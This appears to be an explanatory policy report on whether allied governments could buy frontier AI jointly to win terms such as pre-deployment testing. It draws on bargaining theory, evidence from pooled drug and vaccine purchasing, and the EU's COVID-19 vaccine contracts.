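# Joint purchasing by allied governments as leverage over AI suppliers

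## What is joint purchasing, and why consider it for AI?

In joint procurement, two or more public buyers make a purchase together, or one body buys for all of them. Governments have bought vaccines, natural gas and ammunition this way. Since the summer of 2026, officials and researchers, many of them in Europe, have raised the possibility of doing the same for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. They hope that a buying coalition, a group of governments that agrees to purchase together, could get terms from an AI developer that no member could get alone.

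In an example with made-up figures, six governments would each pay €20 million a year for the same AI service for their ministries. Each also wants its own experts to examine the developer's next model before release, which is called pre-deployment testing. One round of testing would cost the developer €30 million in staff time, delay and risk to its secrets. If one government asks alone and threatens to leave, the developer risks losing €20 million, so it does better to refuse. If all six ask together, accept one shared test and would really leave, refusing would cost the developer €120 million, four times as much as agreeing.

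That sum has to be weighed against what the six ministries would lose by leaving. Tech Policy Press' *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* defines leverage as what a government can credibly demand "because walking away would cost the other side more". If the ministries rely on the service, leaving may hurt them more than it hurts the developer, and a developer that knows this can wait rather than concede.

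### Four forms of joint purchasing

In the loosest form, the six governments tell one another what they pay and which terms they obtained, and then each negotiates alone. If one government has testing rights, a developer can no longer tell its neighbour that no customer gets them. But each refusal still costs the developer only €20 million. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes a loose network of roughly this kind, which includes the EU, the UK, Kenya and Japan. However, its members share information about AI risks rather than prices and contracts, and it was not designed for political action.

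Under a common framework agreement, the governments negotiate the terms once, including the testing clause, and each may place orders later. This avoids five separate negotiations and gives the ministry with the weakest lawyers the same clause as the ministry with the strongest. But the developer is not promised any orders. It has to guess how much of the €120 million it will receive, and it will concede less if it expects less.

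A central purchasing body, which buys or sets up contracts for other public buyers, can remove that doubt. If it signs for a stated quantity on behalf of all six, the developer faces one negotiator and a firm sum. But members may still be free to talk to the developer on their own. A member's separate purchase from a supplier with which the coalition is negotiating is a side deal, and the developer has good reason to offer one to the largest or most impatient member.

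Only a binding commitment to buy jointly or not at all closes that route and puts the full €120 million at risk. Members also give up the most under this arrangement, because each loses its separate outside option, which is what a party gets if the negotiation fails. If talks collapse, all six governments go without the service, including any that would have been happy to accept the developer's standard terms.

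Real arrangements mix these forms. A central purchasing body can run a framework agreement without requiring anyone to order, and governments that make binding commitments on one product may only share information about the next.

### Who sells frontier AI, and how governments buy it

There are few sellers, and the leading ones are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a study of Australia's position, Merchant (2026) counts 73 cutting-edge models from the United States and China in 2024, compared with 13 from the rest of the world. She adds that every model at the true frontier came from the United States, with Chinese developers some months behind. The Record noted in *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* that no frontier laboratory has its headquarters in the EU.

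Chinese developers offer buyers a cheaper alternative by releasing near-frontier models with open weights, which means that anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model. But the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* reports that experts consulted by the EU's AI Office regard non-frontier models as an imperfect substitute. So for work that needs the best model, the realistic alternative to one American developer is usually another American developer.

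A ministry can license an AI model directly from its developer, or buy access through a cloud company from which it already rents storage and computing power. A government can also sign a national agreement for a whole population or sector. Malta did so to give all its citizens access to ChatGPT, and Greece and Estonia have brought ChatGPT into schools (Silva, 2026, *Why “Made in Europe” Won’t Fix AI’s Deeper Problems*).

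Buying AI through a cloud provider may be the easiest route to take without deliberately choosing it. Silva cites a Commission report that found administrations sometimes favour technology companies that already supply them, and she notes that such a buyer might not run a full tender. Her example is the European Parliament's choice of an Anthropic model for its archive assistant. Merchant reports that Australia's AI platform for government agencies runs on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds.

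A coalition that wants to test unreleased models would usually need to negotiate with the developer, even if it buys through a cloud reseller. The reseller can make commitments about uptime, support and where data is stored, but it normally cannot give government experts access to an unreleased model, because the developer controls it. Google is an exception because it sells its own models through its own cloud.

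### What a purchase contract can add

Governments can already impose some duties by law. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the Commission's powers under the EU's AI Act, from 2 August 2026, when the developer of a highly capable model neglects its duties on systemic risk. The Commission can request information and access for evaluation, require the developer to reduce the risks, levy fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, and have the model withdrawn from the market. These powers restrain developers that sell in the EU, but none of the listed powers obliges a developer to sell there, to keep selling, or to give warning before it stops.

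Voluntary arrangements can address access but give the buyer little to enforce. The Commission wants to publish a "Blueprint" by the end of 2026 on how developers should grant European organisations access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. It will be guidance and will not place new obligations on developers.

A contract ties payment to the supplier's duties. Buyers can ask for things that the Commission's powers under the AI Act do not give them, such as a test by their own experts before each new version goes live, or several months' notice before the service ends. If the developer falls short, they can withhold money, claim damages or leave, as far as the contract provides. Safety and security terms are the clauses on how a developer tests, protects, monitors and reports on its models, as distinct from those on price and quantity. Attaching such duties to a purchase is ordinary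 practice. Tech Policy Press' *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* gives the example of cities that buy water treatment chemicals or emergency equipment. They rely on legal rules, outside certification and service level agreements, which set the performance that a supplier must deliver. A contract may be the main binding tool for a government without an AI statute. According to The Record, the UK has no regulation comparable to the AI Act.

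A contract binds only its signatories, and only while it lasts. It also does not override the law of the supplier's home country. In June 2026, for example, a US order cut off foreign customers' access to two Anthropic models. Merchant thinks contractual protections would give Australia a real way to resist US instructions to cloud companies operating there, but she sees no guarantee that Australia would succeed.

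### How large is public demand?

Public authorities in the EU spend around €2.6 trillion a year on procurement, or 15% of GDP, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act*. The Commission's *Public procurement* page gives about €2.5 trillion and 16%, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) gives roughly €2 trillion and 13.6%. The estimates probably differ because they use different years and definitions.

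On any of these counts, the total is a poor guide to governments' bargaining power with an AI developer, because most of the trillions go to things like energy, transport, waste management and social protection. A city's road repair budget, for example, gives it no leverage over OpenAI. Advocates still cite the total as evidence of enormous leverage, and Brookings compares it with the €10 billion in public money behind the EU's planned AI "gigafactories", which are large computing centres.

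The money is also spread across more than 250,000 authorities, which spend about €10 million each on average. Only €600 billion of it, a little under a quarter, is subject to EU procurement rules, according to EU Reporter's *Commission seeks views on the revision of the public procurement directives* (2025).

A coalition could withhold its members' spending on AI models, but there does not seem to be a published figure for that spending. The nearest indicator is a Commission database of almost 2,000 uses of AI in European public administrations. Silva counts only about 200 that involve generative AI, the kind that frontier developers sell. The database counts projects rather than spending, and she warns that the data are too incomplete for sweeping conclusions. *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services* (Chia and Ohlenburg, 2026) estimates public procurement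 in low- and middle-income countries at $5.4 trillion a year and describes AI as a small share of it that is likely to grow. That growth could strengthen a coalition's position, since a developer may make concessions today to win a customer it expects to be large in five years. Where the developer also sells cloud services, as Google does, governments could move their cloud spending as well as their AI spending.

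### Who has proposed pooled demand, and for what

Most people who have proposed pooling demand wanted secure supply or an AI industry of their own. Few were trying to find out whether it can obtain testing access or security terms that single governments cannot.

The most official proposal is half a sentence in the European Commission's July 2026 action plan. When timely access to frontier AI is needed for general use, the Commission "will explore the potential use of funding instruments available, including joint procurement". The wording suggests that the Commission had no such contract at the time, and The Record stresses that the plan has no legal force. Joint procurement is not among the three key actions that close that part of the plan. Those actions do include a separate project on testing, in which the Commission intends to support an EU capacity for evaluating models in 2027, but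 it does not propose to make a joint purchase conditional on a test.

Brookings has worked out the idea in more detail, but its aim is to keep dependence on American and Chinese companies from turning into subordination. Under its proposal, Europe, Japan and South Korea would make binding commitments of a defined share of their purchasing over a defined period, in categories such as critical infrastructure, telecommunications, defence and robotics. Each would open its tenders to the others' suppliers. Companies could then borrow against the guaranteed revenue, much as early orders helped to launch Airbus, and would collect valuable operating data from the first installations. By this standard, the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is a small step. The Brookings scheme focuses on industrial and physical AI, where these countries have strengths, and members could still buy from American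 firms. It would therefore put pressure on OpenAI or Anthropic to offer better terms only indirectly at best, by creating alternatives over many years.

Industrial aims also drive the EU's talk of a "European preference" in public tenders for AI. In the commentary *Procurement in the EU's AI Continent Action Plan*, the procurement law scholar Sanchez-Graells does not see how such a preference fits with international procurement law. Under other plans, governments would pool money to build models instead of buying them. The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that mid-sized economies could reach the frontier by combining their computing power. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that European countries have agreed to set up a joint laboratory, which is due to start work in the second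 quarter of 2027 with initial funding of over €1 billion.

Writers who want to bargain with the Americans tend to propose sources of leverage other than purchasing. *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot*, by Dada and seven others, calls for a coalition of "middle powers", capable states other than the United States and China, to secure access to frontier models. The coalition's leverage would come largely from what its members supply, such as Dutch lithography machines, Korean memory chips and Japanese chipmaking equipment. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), likewise recommends positions in the supply chain that others cannot easily replace. Merchant advises Australia to negotiate on its own, with gallium, land and energy among its assets. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by a group of independent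 experts, also centres on guaranteed access to frontier AI. These writers have thought hard about leverage, so their preference for other sources suggests, though it does not prove, that purchasing power is weak.

Safety is the stated purpose in only a few cases. In a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr propose that middle powers make access to their combined markets conditional on pre-deployment testing and independent audits. A buying coalition might seek similar terms, but this proposal threatens suppliers with exclusion from the whole market, including private customers, which requires regulation rather than procurement. The GovAI Coalition is closer to joint purchasing. It has more than 300 members from federal, state, county and municipal agencies in the United States, and Tech Policy Press' *The Power of the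 Collective Purse* compares its approach to AI vendors with collective bargaining by a trade union. However, its members are all subject to American law, so it doesn't show whether governments of different countries could do the same.

A group of states with a safety aim exists, at least on paper. In autumn 2026, twenty countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, issued a joint statement calling for measures to control frontier models. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes the statement as just a call to action. The UK did not sign, although its AI Security Institute has become a reference point for government testing of frontier models.

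## When does buying together give governments more power?

A negotiated price falls between what the product is worth to the buyer, compared with its next best choice, and what the seller could gain by refusing. The price therefore depends on both sides' alternatives and on how they split the range between these limits. Six governments that sign one contract place a larger order, but this helps them only if it worsens the developer's alternative or improves their own.

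### Why the supplier's costs matter

Chipty and Snyder (1999), in *The Role Of Firm Size In Bilateral Bargaining*, worked out that a merger of buyers improves their position against a single supplier if each additional sale brings a smaller gain than the one before, and weakens it if each brings a larger gain.

Suppose two buyers each want one unit and value it at 5, and every deal splits the gains equally between buyer and supplier. The first unit costs the supplier 1 and the second costs 3. When the buyers negotiate separately, the supplier expects to make the other sale anyway, so it treats each buyer's order as the one that requires the second unit. The gain from each order is then 5 minus 3, or 2. Each buyer pays 4, which covers the supplier's cost of 3 and gives it half the gain.

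If the buyers negotiate together, the supplier stands to lose both sales. The two units together are worth 10 and cost 4, a gain of 6. The supplier recovers its cost and takes half the gain, so the buyers pay 7 in total, or 3.5 each. Pooling helps them because the negotiation then includes the cheap first unit.

If both units cost 2, pooling doesn't change the price, because neither unit is cheaper than the other. A separate buyer pays 3.5, which is the cost of 2 plus half of the gain of 3, and buyers who pool also pay 3.5 each. If the first unit costs 3 and the second costs 1, pooling makes the buyers worse off.

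| Cost of first unit | Cost of second unit | Price each pays alone | Price each pays together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3.5 |

Normann, Ruffle and Snyder tested the prediction in *Do buyer-size discounts depend on the curvature of the surplus function?*, using 72 paid participants at Royal Holloway. In each market, one seller faced two buyers who wanted one unit each and a third who wanted two. Every unit was worth 100 to its buyer, and four units always cost the seller 80 in total, but the experimenters varied the cost of each successive unit. When each further unit cost more (0, 5, 15 and then 60), the large buyer bid 12% less per unit than the small ones. When every unit cost 20, or when costs fell from 60 to 0, large and small buyers bid almost the same per unit.

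Discounts appeared where the theory predicted them, but they were much smaller than predicted. In theory, the large buyer should have bid 37.5 per unit and the small buyers 60, a gap of more than a third. The experiment also gives little support to the fear that falling costs penalise large buyers.

*Pooled Procurement of Drugs in Low and Middle Income Countries* (Dubois, Lefouili and Straub, 2020) models several competing firms and assumes that separate buyers accept the price offered, while a central agency can bargain. Under that assumption, pooling lowers prices whatever the shape of the supplier's costs. A small ministry that accepts an AI developer's standard terms is in much the same position as those separate buyers. A large country that already negotiates with the developer is closer to Chipty and Snyder's buyers, and has less to gain from pooling.

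### Which case fits AI?

Developers spend heavily on research and training before they sell anything. After that, the main cost of serving another customer is computing time. When capacity is plentiful, that cost should be roughly the same for each additional customer, as in the middle row of the table, so a larger order earns no discount by itself.

When capacity is scarce, a developer can serve one more government only by renting more expensive computers or turning away another customer. This resembles the top row, where pooling helps. But the discount depends on how much the developer's cost rises between the first and last units the coalition buys. If the coalition's purchases take up 1% or 2% of the developer's capacity, those units cost almost the same, and the discount shrinks towards zero.

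Scarcity also gives the developer better alternatives to a deal with the coalition, because other customers are waiting for the same capacity. It makes leaving harder for the coalition, which must find room for six governments elsewhere at once. Dubois and colleagues describe a model by Inderst and Montez in which a larger buyer and its suppliers become more dependent on each other, so prices can rise or fall. A shortage of computing power is therefore a poor reason to expect a discount, even though the simple theory implies one.

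The bottom row would apply if the coalition had to cover a large initial cost. Raskovich (2003), in *Pivotal Buyers and Bargaining Position*, showed that a buyer whose order determines whether the supplier produces at all can end up in a weaker bargaining position, because it must cover any costs the other customers' payments don't or go without. No plausible coalition's order would determine whether OpenAI trains its next general model, but one might well determine whether a developer builds a special version for classified government networks. In that case, the coalition should expect to pay for most of the work.

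### Why safety terms are different

Many safety terms, including pre-deployment testing, cost a developer about the same however many customers ask for them. The developer prepares secure access, assigns staff and answers questions once, whether the test is for one government or six.

Suppose a testing arrangement costs the developer €20 million a year, and each government contract earns it €5 million a year after the cost of providing the service. The developer would refuse if one government demanded the arrangement, because it could lose only €5 million, but would agree if the demand came from six governments that would really leave, because it could lose €30 million. With four, it would break even.

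The earlier example compared the €30 million cost of testing with the full price of the €20 million contracts. Profit is the better measure, because a developer that loses a customer no longer pays to serve it. If a quarter of each contract is profit, losing all six governments would cost the developer €30 million rather than €120 million. That equals the cost of the test, so the developer would have no financial reason to agree to it.

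A large fixed cost can make pooling useful or harmful, depending on whether someone else is already paying it. Pooling was harmful in the bottom row of the table because each separate buyer could rely on the other sale to cover the expensive first unit. If no customer has yet paid for a test, a government that asks alone is in the position Raskovich describes and would have to offer at least €15 million on top of its contract. Six governments together could buy the test outright for about €3.3 million each, even with no leverage.

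The argument is weaker when a developer already runs such tests for one government, because sharing the results with a second costs little extra. It also does not apply to terms whose cost rises with every customer, such as a separate data centre in each country.

### Rivalry, expertise and the threat to leave

Governments that want the same scarce thing can drive up its price for one another. If a developer offers early access to three governments and six want it, each has reason to outbid the rest. They can also compete by dropping requests that the developer dislikes, such as a test before release. If the six form a coalition and seek one arrangement for all of them, they stop competing with one another, though they still compete with banks, software companies and other governments.

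Members can also share experts. If a team of model evaluators and contract lawyers costs €6 million a year, six governments splitting the cost equally pay €1 million each. They save this money even if the developer concedes nothing. The experts also make any concessions more useful, because a developer is likely to offer a superficial evaluation to a ministry that cannot tell it from a thorough one.

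A joint threat to switch suppliers may matter more than either. Normann and colleagues cite two field studies in which large buyers got discounts from competing suppliers but not from a monopolist. This fits the idea that large buyers' power comes from being able to take their business elsewhere. A coalition can prepare to switch by keeping a second developer's model tested and connected to its members' systems, a cost that a single ministry might be unable to justify.

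Having fewer independent buyers may still help against a monopolist. In an experiment by Engle-Warnick and Ruffle, two buyers got significantly lower prices from a single seller than four buyers did. In other theories, large buyers have leverage because they can credibly threaten to make the product themselves. The planned European frontier laboratory comes closest to such a threat, but it has not started work.

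### What pooled buying did for medicine prices

The best measurements of pooled public buying come from medicines. Dubois and colleagues studied 40 drugs in seven low- and middle-income countries, mostly between 2015 and 2017. They compared what central public buyers, separate public buyers and private buyers paid for the same drugs in the same country and year. Central public buyers paid about 33% less for identical products. But governments may centralise the purchases on which they expect to save most, and correcting for this reduced the estimated discount to 15%.

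The discount also shrank where fewer firms supplied the market. Dubois and colleagues measured concentration by adding up the squares of the suppliers' market shares, so that a monopoly scores 100% and two equal firms score 50%. In their preferred estimate, the discount disappeared at 46%. Without the correction for governments' choices, it lasted until 87%, so the threshold is uncertain. If it is 46%, buying centrally would bring no discount from two equal suppliers. Whether this applies to frontier AI depends on how many developers a ministry would accept as substitutes.

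*Procurement Institutions and Essential Drug Supply in Low and Middle-Income Countries* (Wang and Zahur, 2024) examined pooling between countries, which is closer to a buying coalition than the pooling within a country described above. It used data on purchases by 106 countries from 2007 to 2017 of drugs against HIV, malaria, tuberculosis and other infections to estimate how the price a country paid for the same drug changed with the way it bought the drug.

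Wang and Zahur found that drugs bought through the Global Fund, which finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, were 30% cheaper than drugs bought directly from manufacturers. Drugs bought through United Nations bodies were 23% cheaper. The discounts were 20% and 13% when measured order by order, which gives more weight to large countries. Countries choose how they buy, which could skew the comparison, so Wang and Zahur also used each country's choices for its other drugs to correct for this, and found a Global Fund discount of about 21%.

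Wang and Zahur attribute the savings from buying drugs through the Global Fund mainly to joint negotiation, which gave separate orders the same agreed prices. The size of individual orders explained little of the savings. Countries that bought little of a drug saved 43%, compared with 22% for those that bought a lot. This supports the idea that pooling most helps buyers with little bargaining power of their own.

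Wang and Zahur's result on concentration differs from that of Dubois and colleagues. International pooling saved 37% where supply was concentrated and 20% where it was not, while pooling within a country saved less where supply was concentrated. Wang and Zahur suggest that a large international buyer has bargaining power against a dominant supplier that a national buyer lacks. This is the most encouraging finding for an AI coalition, but most of these drugs were off patent, and "concentrated" only meant above the median for the sample. The Global Fund discount was also only 15% for drugs approved since 1997, compared with 36% for those approved before 1990.

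The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) reports larger savings from its Revolving Fund, which has bought vaccines for countries in the Americas for more than 45 years. *Importance of Pooled Procurement* (Cornejo, 2026) puts the savings at around 50% for 42 countries and territories. According to PAHO's *The Revolving Fund for Access to Vaccines, an Engine of Equity*, members would have paid 75% more for vaccines outside the fund between 2018 and 2022, a saving of about 43%. PAHO says comparable countries elsewhere pay two or three times the fund's price for one pneumococcal vaccine.

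These are the organisation's own estimates, and they deserve less weight than studies that follow the same drug in the same country. The fund also has leverage besides its size. *The Right Shot*, a report by Médecins Sans Frontières, describes a clause that guarantees the fund the lowest price in the world. Companies dislike this clause, and some of the saving may come from it. An AI coalition could ask for a similar clause on safety, which would give its members any testing or reporting right that a developer gives another customer.

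### What pooling costs

Pooling orders can delay delivery. Drugs bought directly took an average of 132 days to arrive after ordering, and those bought through the Global Fund's scheme took about 105 days longer. Countries had to order early so that the fund could combine their requests and reach the volumes that triggered lower prices. But the share of late deliveries fell by 26 percentage points. A longer, more predictable wait may be acceptable for a malaria drug that has existed for decades. Frontier AI developers, however, release new models every few months, so a coalition could finish negotiating over a model just as its successor appears. The delay is not inevitable, since purchases through the United Nations took no longer than direct ones, but those discounts were smaller.

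Members may also want different things. Suppose three of the six governments would leave over testing and the other three only over where the developer stores their data. The threat to leave over testing is then worth €15 million, which no longer covers the test's €20 million cost. A coalition can promise that all its members will leave over either demand, but some must then give up a service over a term they care little about. Membership can also affect the price. Dubois and colleagues cite a study of Brazilian public purchasing in which adding buyers with poor credit could raise the price for the whole group.

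A large joint contract may leave fewer suppliers to choose from next time. Of the drugs in Dubois and colleagues' sample, the central public channel in the Philippines bought eight from four manufacturers, while separate public buyers there bought 21 drugs from 163 manufacturers. These figures show how few firms a central buyer may deal with, but they do not prove that central buying drove any out, because the two channels bought different ranges of drugs.

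Strict purchasing terms can have a similar effect. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, favour using procurement standards to shape AI, but concede that compliance costs can keep firms out and weaken competition. An established American developer can afford a compliance department more easily than a new European one can. A coalition that wants a credible threat to switch suppliers has to avoid setting terms that the alternative suppliers can't afford to meet.

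### How much would a coalition weigh?

Tomei and colleagues cite the US military, which has a budget of $916 billion a year, as a buyer whose standards shape what its suppliers make. Frontier AI developers do not depend on governments in that way. In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. Annualised revenue is an unaudited figure, usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and can differ from actual revenue over a full year.

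There is no published total for government spending on frontier AI, so any comparison has to use a hypothetical figure. A coalition that spent $1 billion a year with one developer would account for about 1.5% of a $65 billion annual revenue run rate. The six ministries in the earlier example, with €120 million between them, would account for about 0.2%. A coalition of either size would be too small to expect much of a volume discount.

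Whether a developer accepts a safety term depends less on the coalition's share of its revenue than on how the profit at stake compares with the cost of the term. If a quarter of the $1 billion were profit, losing the coalition would cost the developer $250 million a year, roughly ten times as much as the €20 million testing arrangement. The developer would also have to consider whether other customers would demand the same. Even so, a coalition that provides 1.5% of a developer's revenue could make it worthwhile for the developer to agree to such a test.

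A term that delays a release costs the developer far more, because it affects every customer. At an annual run rate of $65 billion, a developer takes in $1.25 billion a week. If holding back a new model cost it a tenth of that, a two-week delay would use up the entire $250 million. A coalition of this size could more realistically ask for testing during the developer's own launch preparations than for the right to postpone the launch.

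## What did the EU gain by buying COVID-19 vaccines together?

The 27 EU governments that bought COVID-19 vaccines together were a very large customer, while a coalition buying AI would probably be a small one. Between August 2020 and November 2021, the European Commission signed contracts on the governments' behalf for up to 4.6 billion doses, which were expected to cost close to €71 billion. Every member got access to the same range of vaccines in proportion to its population. But deliveries ran late in early 2021, when governments needed doses most, and by 2022 some countries no longer wanted the doses they had committed to buy. Much of the evidence comes from *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2022) by the European Court of Auditors, the EU's own auditor, whose staff read the contracts and surveyed the national officials who oversaw them.

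### How the scheme worked

In early 2020 the Commission had no legal power to buy vaccines for member states, and the EU's joint procurement procedure was too slow for an emergency. EU governments changed the rules in April so that the Commission could negotiate for them. Meanwhile, Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands had formed their own alliance, and on 13 June AstraZeneca announced a deal with them for up to 400 million doses. Within days, the Commission and the member states agreed to buy together, and their negotiators took over the AstraZeneca deal on behalf of all 27 countries.

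The European Commission's *Agreement with Member States on procuring Covid-19 vaccines* (2020) made the Commission responsible for negotiating advance purchase agreements (APAs) and the member states responsible for buying the doses. APAs are contracts to buy a product before it is approved or produced, usually with a payment up front.

A steering board with one representative from each country oversaw the talks and approved the results. A joint team of Commission officials and representatives of seven member states did the negotiating, in small groups that each dealt with one manufacturer. At least four governments had to support opening talks with a company.

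The negotiators settled price, volume, liability and delivery in a non-binding "term sheet" before the Commission launched a formal tender, which gave the company ten days to reply. For the first nine contracts, the auditors found that the tender added nothing to the main terms.

The down payments came from the Emergency Support Instrument, an EU fund for disasters. The Commission put in €2.15 billion and member states added €750 million. By the end of 2021, manufacturers had received more than €2.55 billion of this, which helped them develop vaccines and prepare factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work. The down payment counted towards the price of the doses if regulators approved the vaccine, but otherwise the EU might not recover all of it.

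Some contracts only gave governments the right to buy, and each could decide later whether to use it. If a contract obliged them to buy, the Commission had to send them the terms in advance. Governments then had five working days to opt out, and the contract bound any that did not. Member states also promised not to start their own advance purchases from the same manufacturers.

The EU negotiated jointly, and the Commission divided the doses by population. Each government then signed an order form with the manufacturer, paid for its share and took delivery. The first contract with Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech, which the Commission released in part as *Advance Purchase Agreement* (2026), didn't require the companies to supply a country that hadn't signed its form.

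### What the EU bought, and when

The auditors list 11 contracts with eight manufacturers:

| Manufacturer | Contracted doses (millions) | Optional doses (millions) | Contracts signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca | 300 | 100 | August 2020 |
| Sanofi/GSK | 0 | 300 | September 2020 |
| Janssen | 200 | 200 | October 2020 |
| CureVac | 225 | 180 | November 2020 |
| Pfizer/BioNTech | 1,300 | 1,100 | November 2020, February and May 2021 |
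| Moderna | 230 | 230 | December 2020, February 2021 |
| Novavax | 100 | 100 | August 2021 |
| Valneva | 24 | 36 | November 2021 |

Almost half of the 4.6 billion doses were optional purchases. Pfizer and BioNTech were to supply more than half of the rest. By the end of 2021, manufacturers had delivered almost 952 million doses, and 80% of adults in the EU were fully vaccinated.

The EU started later than the two countries the auditors compared it with. The UK launched its vaccine taskforce on 17 April 2020, and the United States announced its own programme, Operation Warp Speed, on 15 May. The EU's steering board dates from 18 June. But by the end of November the EU and the UK had each signed five advance purchase agreements. The late start therefore only partly explains what followed, and the terms of the agreements also differed.

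The UK secured priority delivery in four of its five contracts, although some of these clauses covered only part of the order. None of the EU's eight advance purchase agreements explicitly gave it priority if demand exceeded supply. The UK also paid more per resident up front, about £14 (£914 million in total) compared with about €6 in the EU, and committed another £302 million to manufacturing capacity. The United States could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers'. Five of its six agreements also allowed officials to work inside the manufacturers' facilities.

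A country of 67 million people got a contract term that a coalition of about 450 million did not. Providing money early and being willing to fund factories seem to have mattered more than the size of the order.

### Did the EU pay less?

The EU paid an average of about €15 per dose, according to the European Court of Auditors. The UK paid about £10, or roughly €12 at 2021 exchange rates. The United States committed at least $28.2 billion for 1.7 billion doses, or $16.60 (roughly €14) each. On these figures, the EU paid the most per dose even though it had the largest population of the three.

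However, the averages are a crude comparison because each buyer chose a different mix of vaccines, signed contracts at different times and contributed different amounts to research and production. They also don't show what Portugal or Latvia would have paid alone, which is needed to judge what pooling saved. Wang and Zahur measured savings on established medicines by comparing purchases of the same drug, but no official comparison of that kind seems to exist for the EU's vaccines.

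Secrecy about prices makes it hard to estimate what the EU gained. Watchdog Poland (2026), a transparency group, notes that the Commission still withheld prices when it released the first Pfizer contract in July 2026. Most publicly known prices for individual vaccines therefore come from leaks and press reports.

Court documents provide a check on one of the leaked prices. In 2023 the Financial Times reported a proposal under which countries would pay half price, about €10, for each Pfizer dose they cancelled, according to Brussels Signal's *EU scales back Covid vaccine purchases; contract secrecy remains* (2023). That implied a full price of about €20. Mediafax's *Polonia refuză să plătească 1,3 miliarde de euro pentru vaccinurile Pfizer* reports that Pfizer later claimed €564.34 million from Romania for 28,940,613 doses. That works out to €19.50 per dose. The press figure for the 2021 contract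 was therefore close to the truth, but leaked prices for the other contracts deserve less confidence without a similar check.

### What could the EU do when deliveries fell short?

Most of the contracts had only provisional delivery schedules. Four of the 11 explicitly exempted the manufacturer from liability for delays. Five let the EU end the contract or cancel orders after a long enough delay, but cancelling was of little use to governments that needed the doses.

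In their first contract with the EU, Pfizer and BioNTech estimated that they would deliver 25 million doses by the end of 2020 and 40, 60 and 75 million in the next three quarters. If they were late, member states could cancel their orders only in a few narrow cases, such as a failure to deliver any doses by 15 November 2021. Even then, a country could leave only if the Commission had first ended the agreement for everyone.

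By the end of June 2021, AstraZeneca and Janssen had each delivered a third of the agreed volumes. The Commission could block vaccine exports from the EU but regarded this as a last resort. One shipment was stopped this way. The auditors concluded that the Commission had "limited leverage to overcome supply challenges".

The Commission took only AstraZeneca to court. In the first quarter of 2021, the company delivered 30 million doses instead of 120 million. It had promised to use its "best reasonable efforts" to supply 300 million by the end of June (Cyprus Mail, 2021). According to DW, AstraZeneca's lawyer argued that this obliged the company to try, but not to deliver the full volume. The EU's lawyer replied that a six-month delay was plainly a failure.

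The dispute was partly about the Oxford Biomedica plant in Britain, which the contract listed as a manufacturing site but whose output AstraZeneca had reserved for the UK. According to extracts in the European Commission's *Belgian Court orders AstraZeneca to deliver vaccine doses to the EU* (2021), the Brussels court decided that a "normally diligent and prudent" pharmaceutical company in the same crisis would not have kept its most productive contractual site from the EU while deliveries were so far behind. "Best reasonable efforts" therefore required AstraZeneca to use the means named in the contract, but did not guarantee a number of doses by a certain date.

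On 18 June 2021 the court ordered AstraZeneca to deliver 50 million doses in three instalments by 27 September, with a penalty of €10 for each missing dose. The Commission had asked for 90 million by the end of June. Including earlier deliveries, the order required 80.2 million doses. DW noted that the company had already supplied 70 million, which left about 10 million to deliver in three months.

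Both sides claimed victory. The Commission pointed to the court's finding of a serious and intentional breach. In a statement carried in American Pharmaceutical Review's *AstraZeneca Welcomes Court Ruling on Supply of COVID-19 Vaccine to Europe*, AstraZeneca stressed that the court had rejected the other measures and found that the EU had no right of priority over other customers.

The Commission and AstraZeneca settled in September. The company agreed to supply 60 million doses by the end of that month, 75 million by the end of the year and 65 million more by March 2022, and the Commission dropped its claims for compensation. The last doses would arrive up to nine months after the original target. Suing together probably helped small countries that would have struggled to bring such a case alone. But a court order could not supply doses that the company had not made, and this one came after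 the worst of the shortage. A clearer duty in the contract, with an automatic penalty for delay, might have helped sooner.

### How did the shortage become a surplus?

In March 2021, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen held the preliminary talks for a third Pfizer contract herself. The joint negotiating team took no part, contrary to the Commission's decision on how to buy vaccines. The auditors asked for records of the talks and received none. Her text messages with Pfizer's chief executive became the subject of a separate dispute.

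The contract, signed on 19 May, covered 900 million doses for 2022 and 2023, enough for two per EU resident, with an option on another 900 million. The Commission told the auditors that it relied on Pfizer because the company had shown it could deliver.

Romania's share was about 39 million doses. *Factura Pfizer de 600 de milioane de euro* (Andronic, 2026) reports an interview in which the health minister, Alexandru Rogobete, explained how the country came to take them. He said Romania already had 11 million unused Pfizer doses and contracts with three other manufacturers. The government approved a memorandum on the purchase, did not answer the Commission within the five days, and so accepted its allocation. Rogobete was criticising an earlier government, but his account matches the procedure in the June 2020 agreement.

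Demand for vaccination then fell sharply. In April 2022 Poland stopped accepting and paying for deliveries, citing lower demand and the cost of receiving refugees from Ukraine. In 2023 the Commission and Pfizer renegotiated the contract at the request of eastern European countries. Brussels Signal reported that the EU would cut its purchases by about a third. Under the proposals it described, countries would pay less overall but would still owe half price for cancelled doses. They would receive the remaining doses over a longer period, up to 2026.

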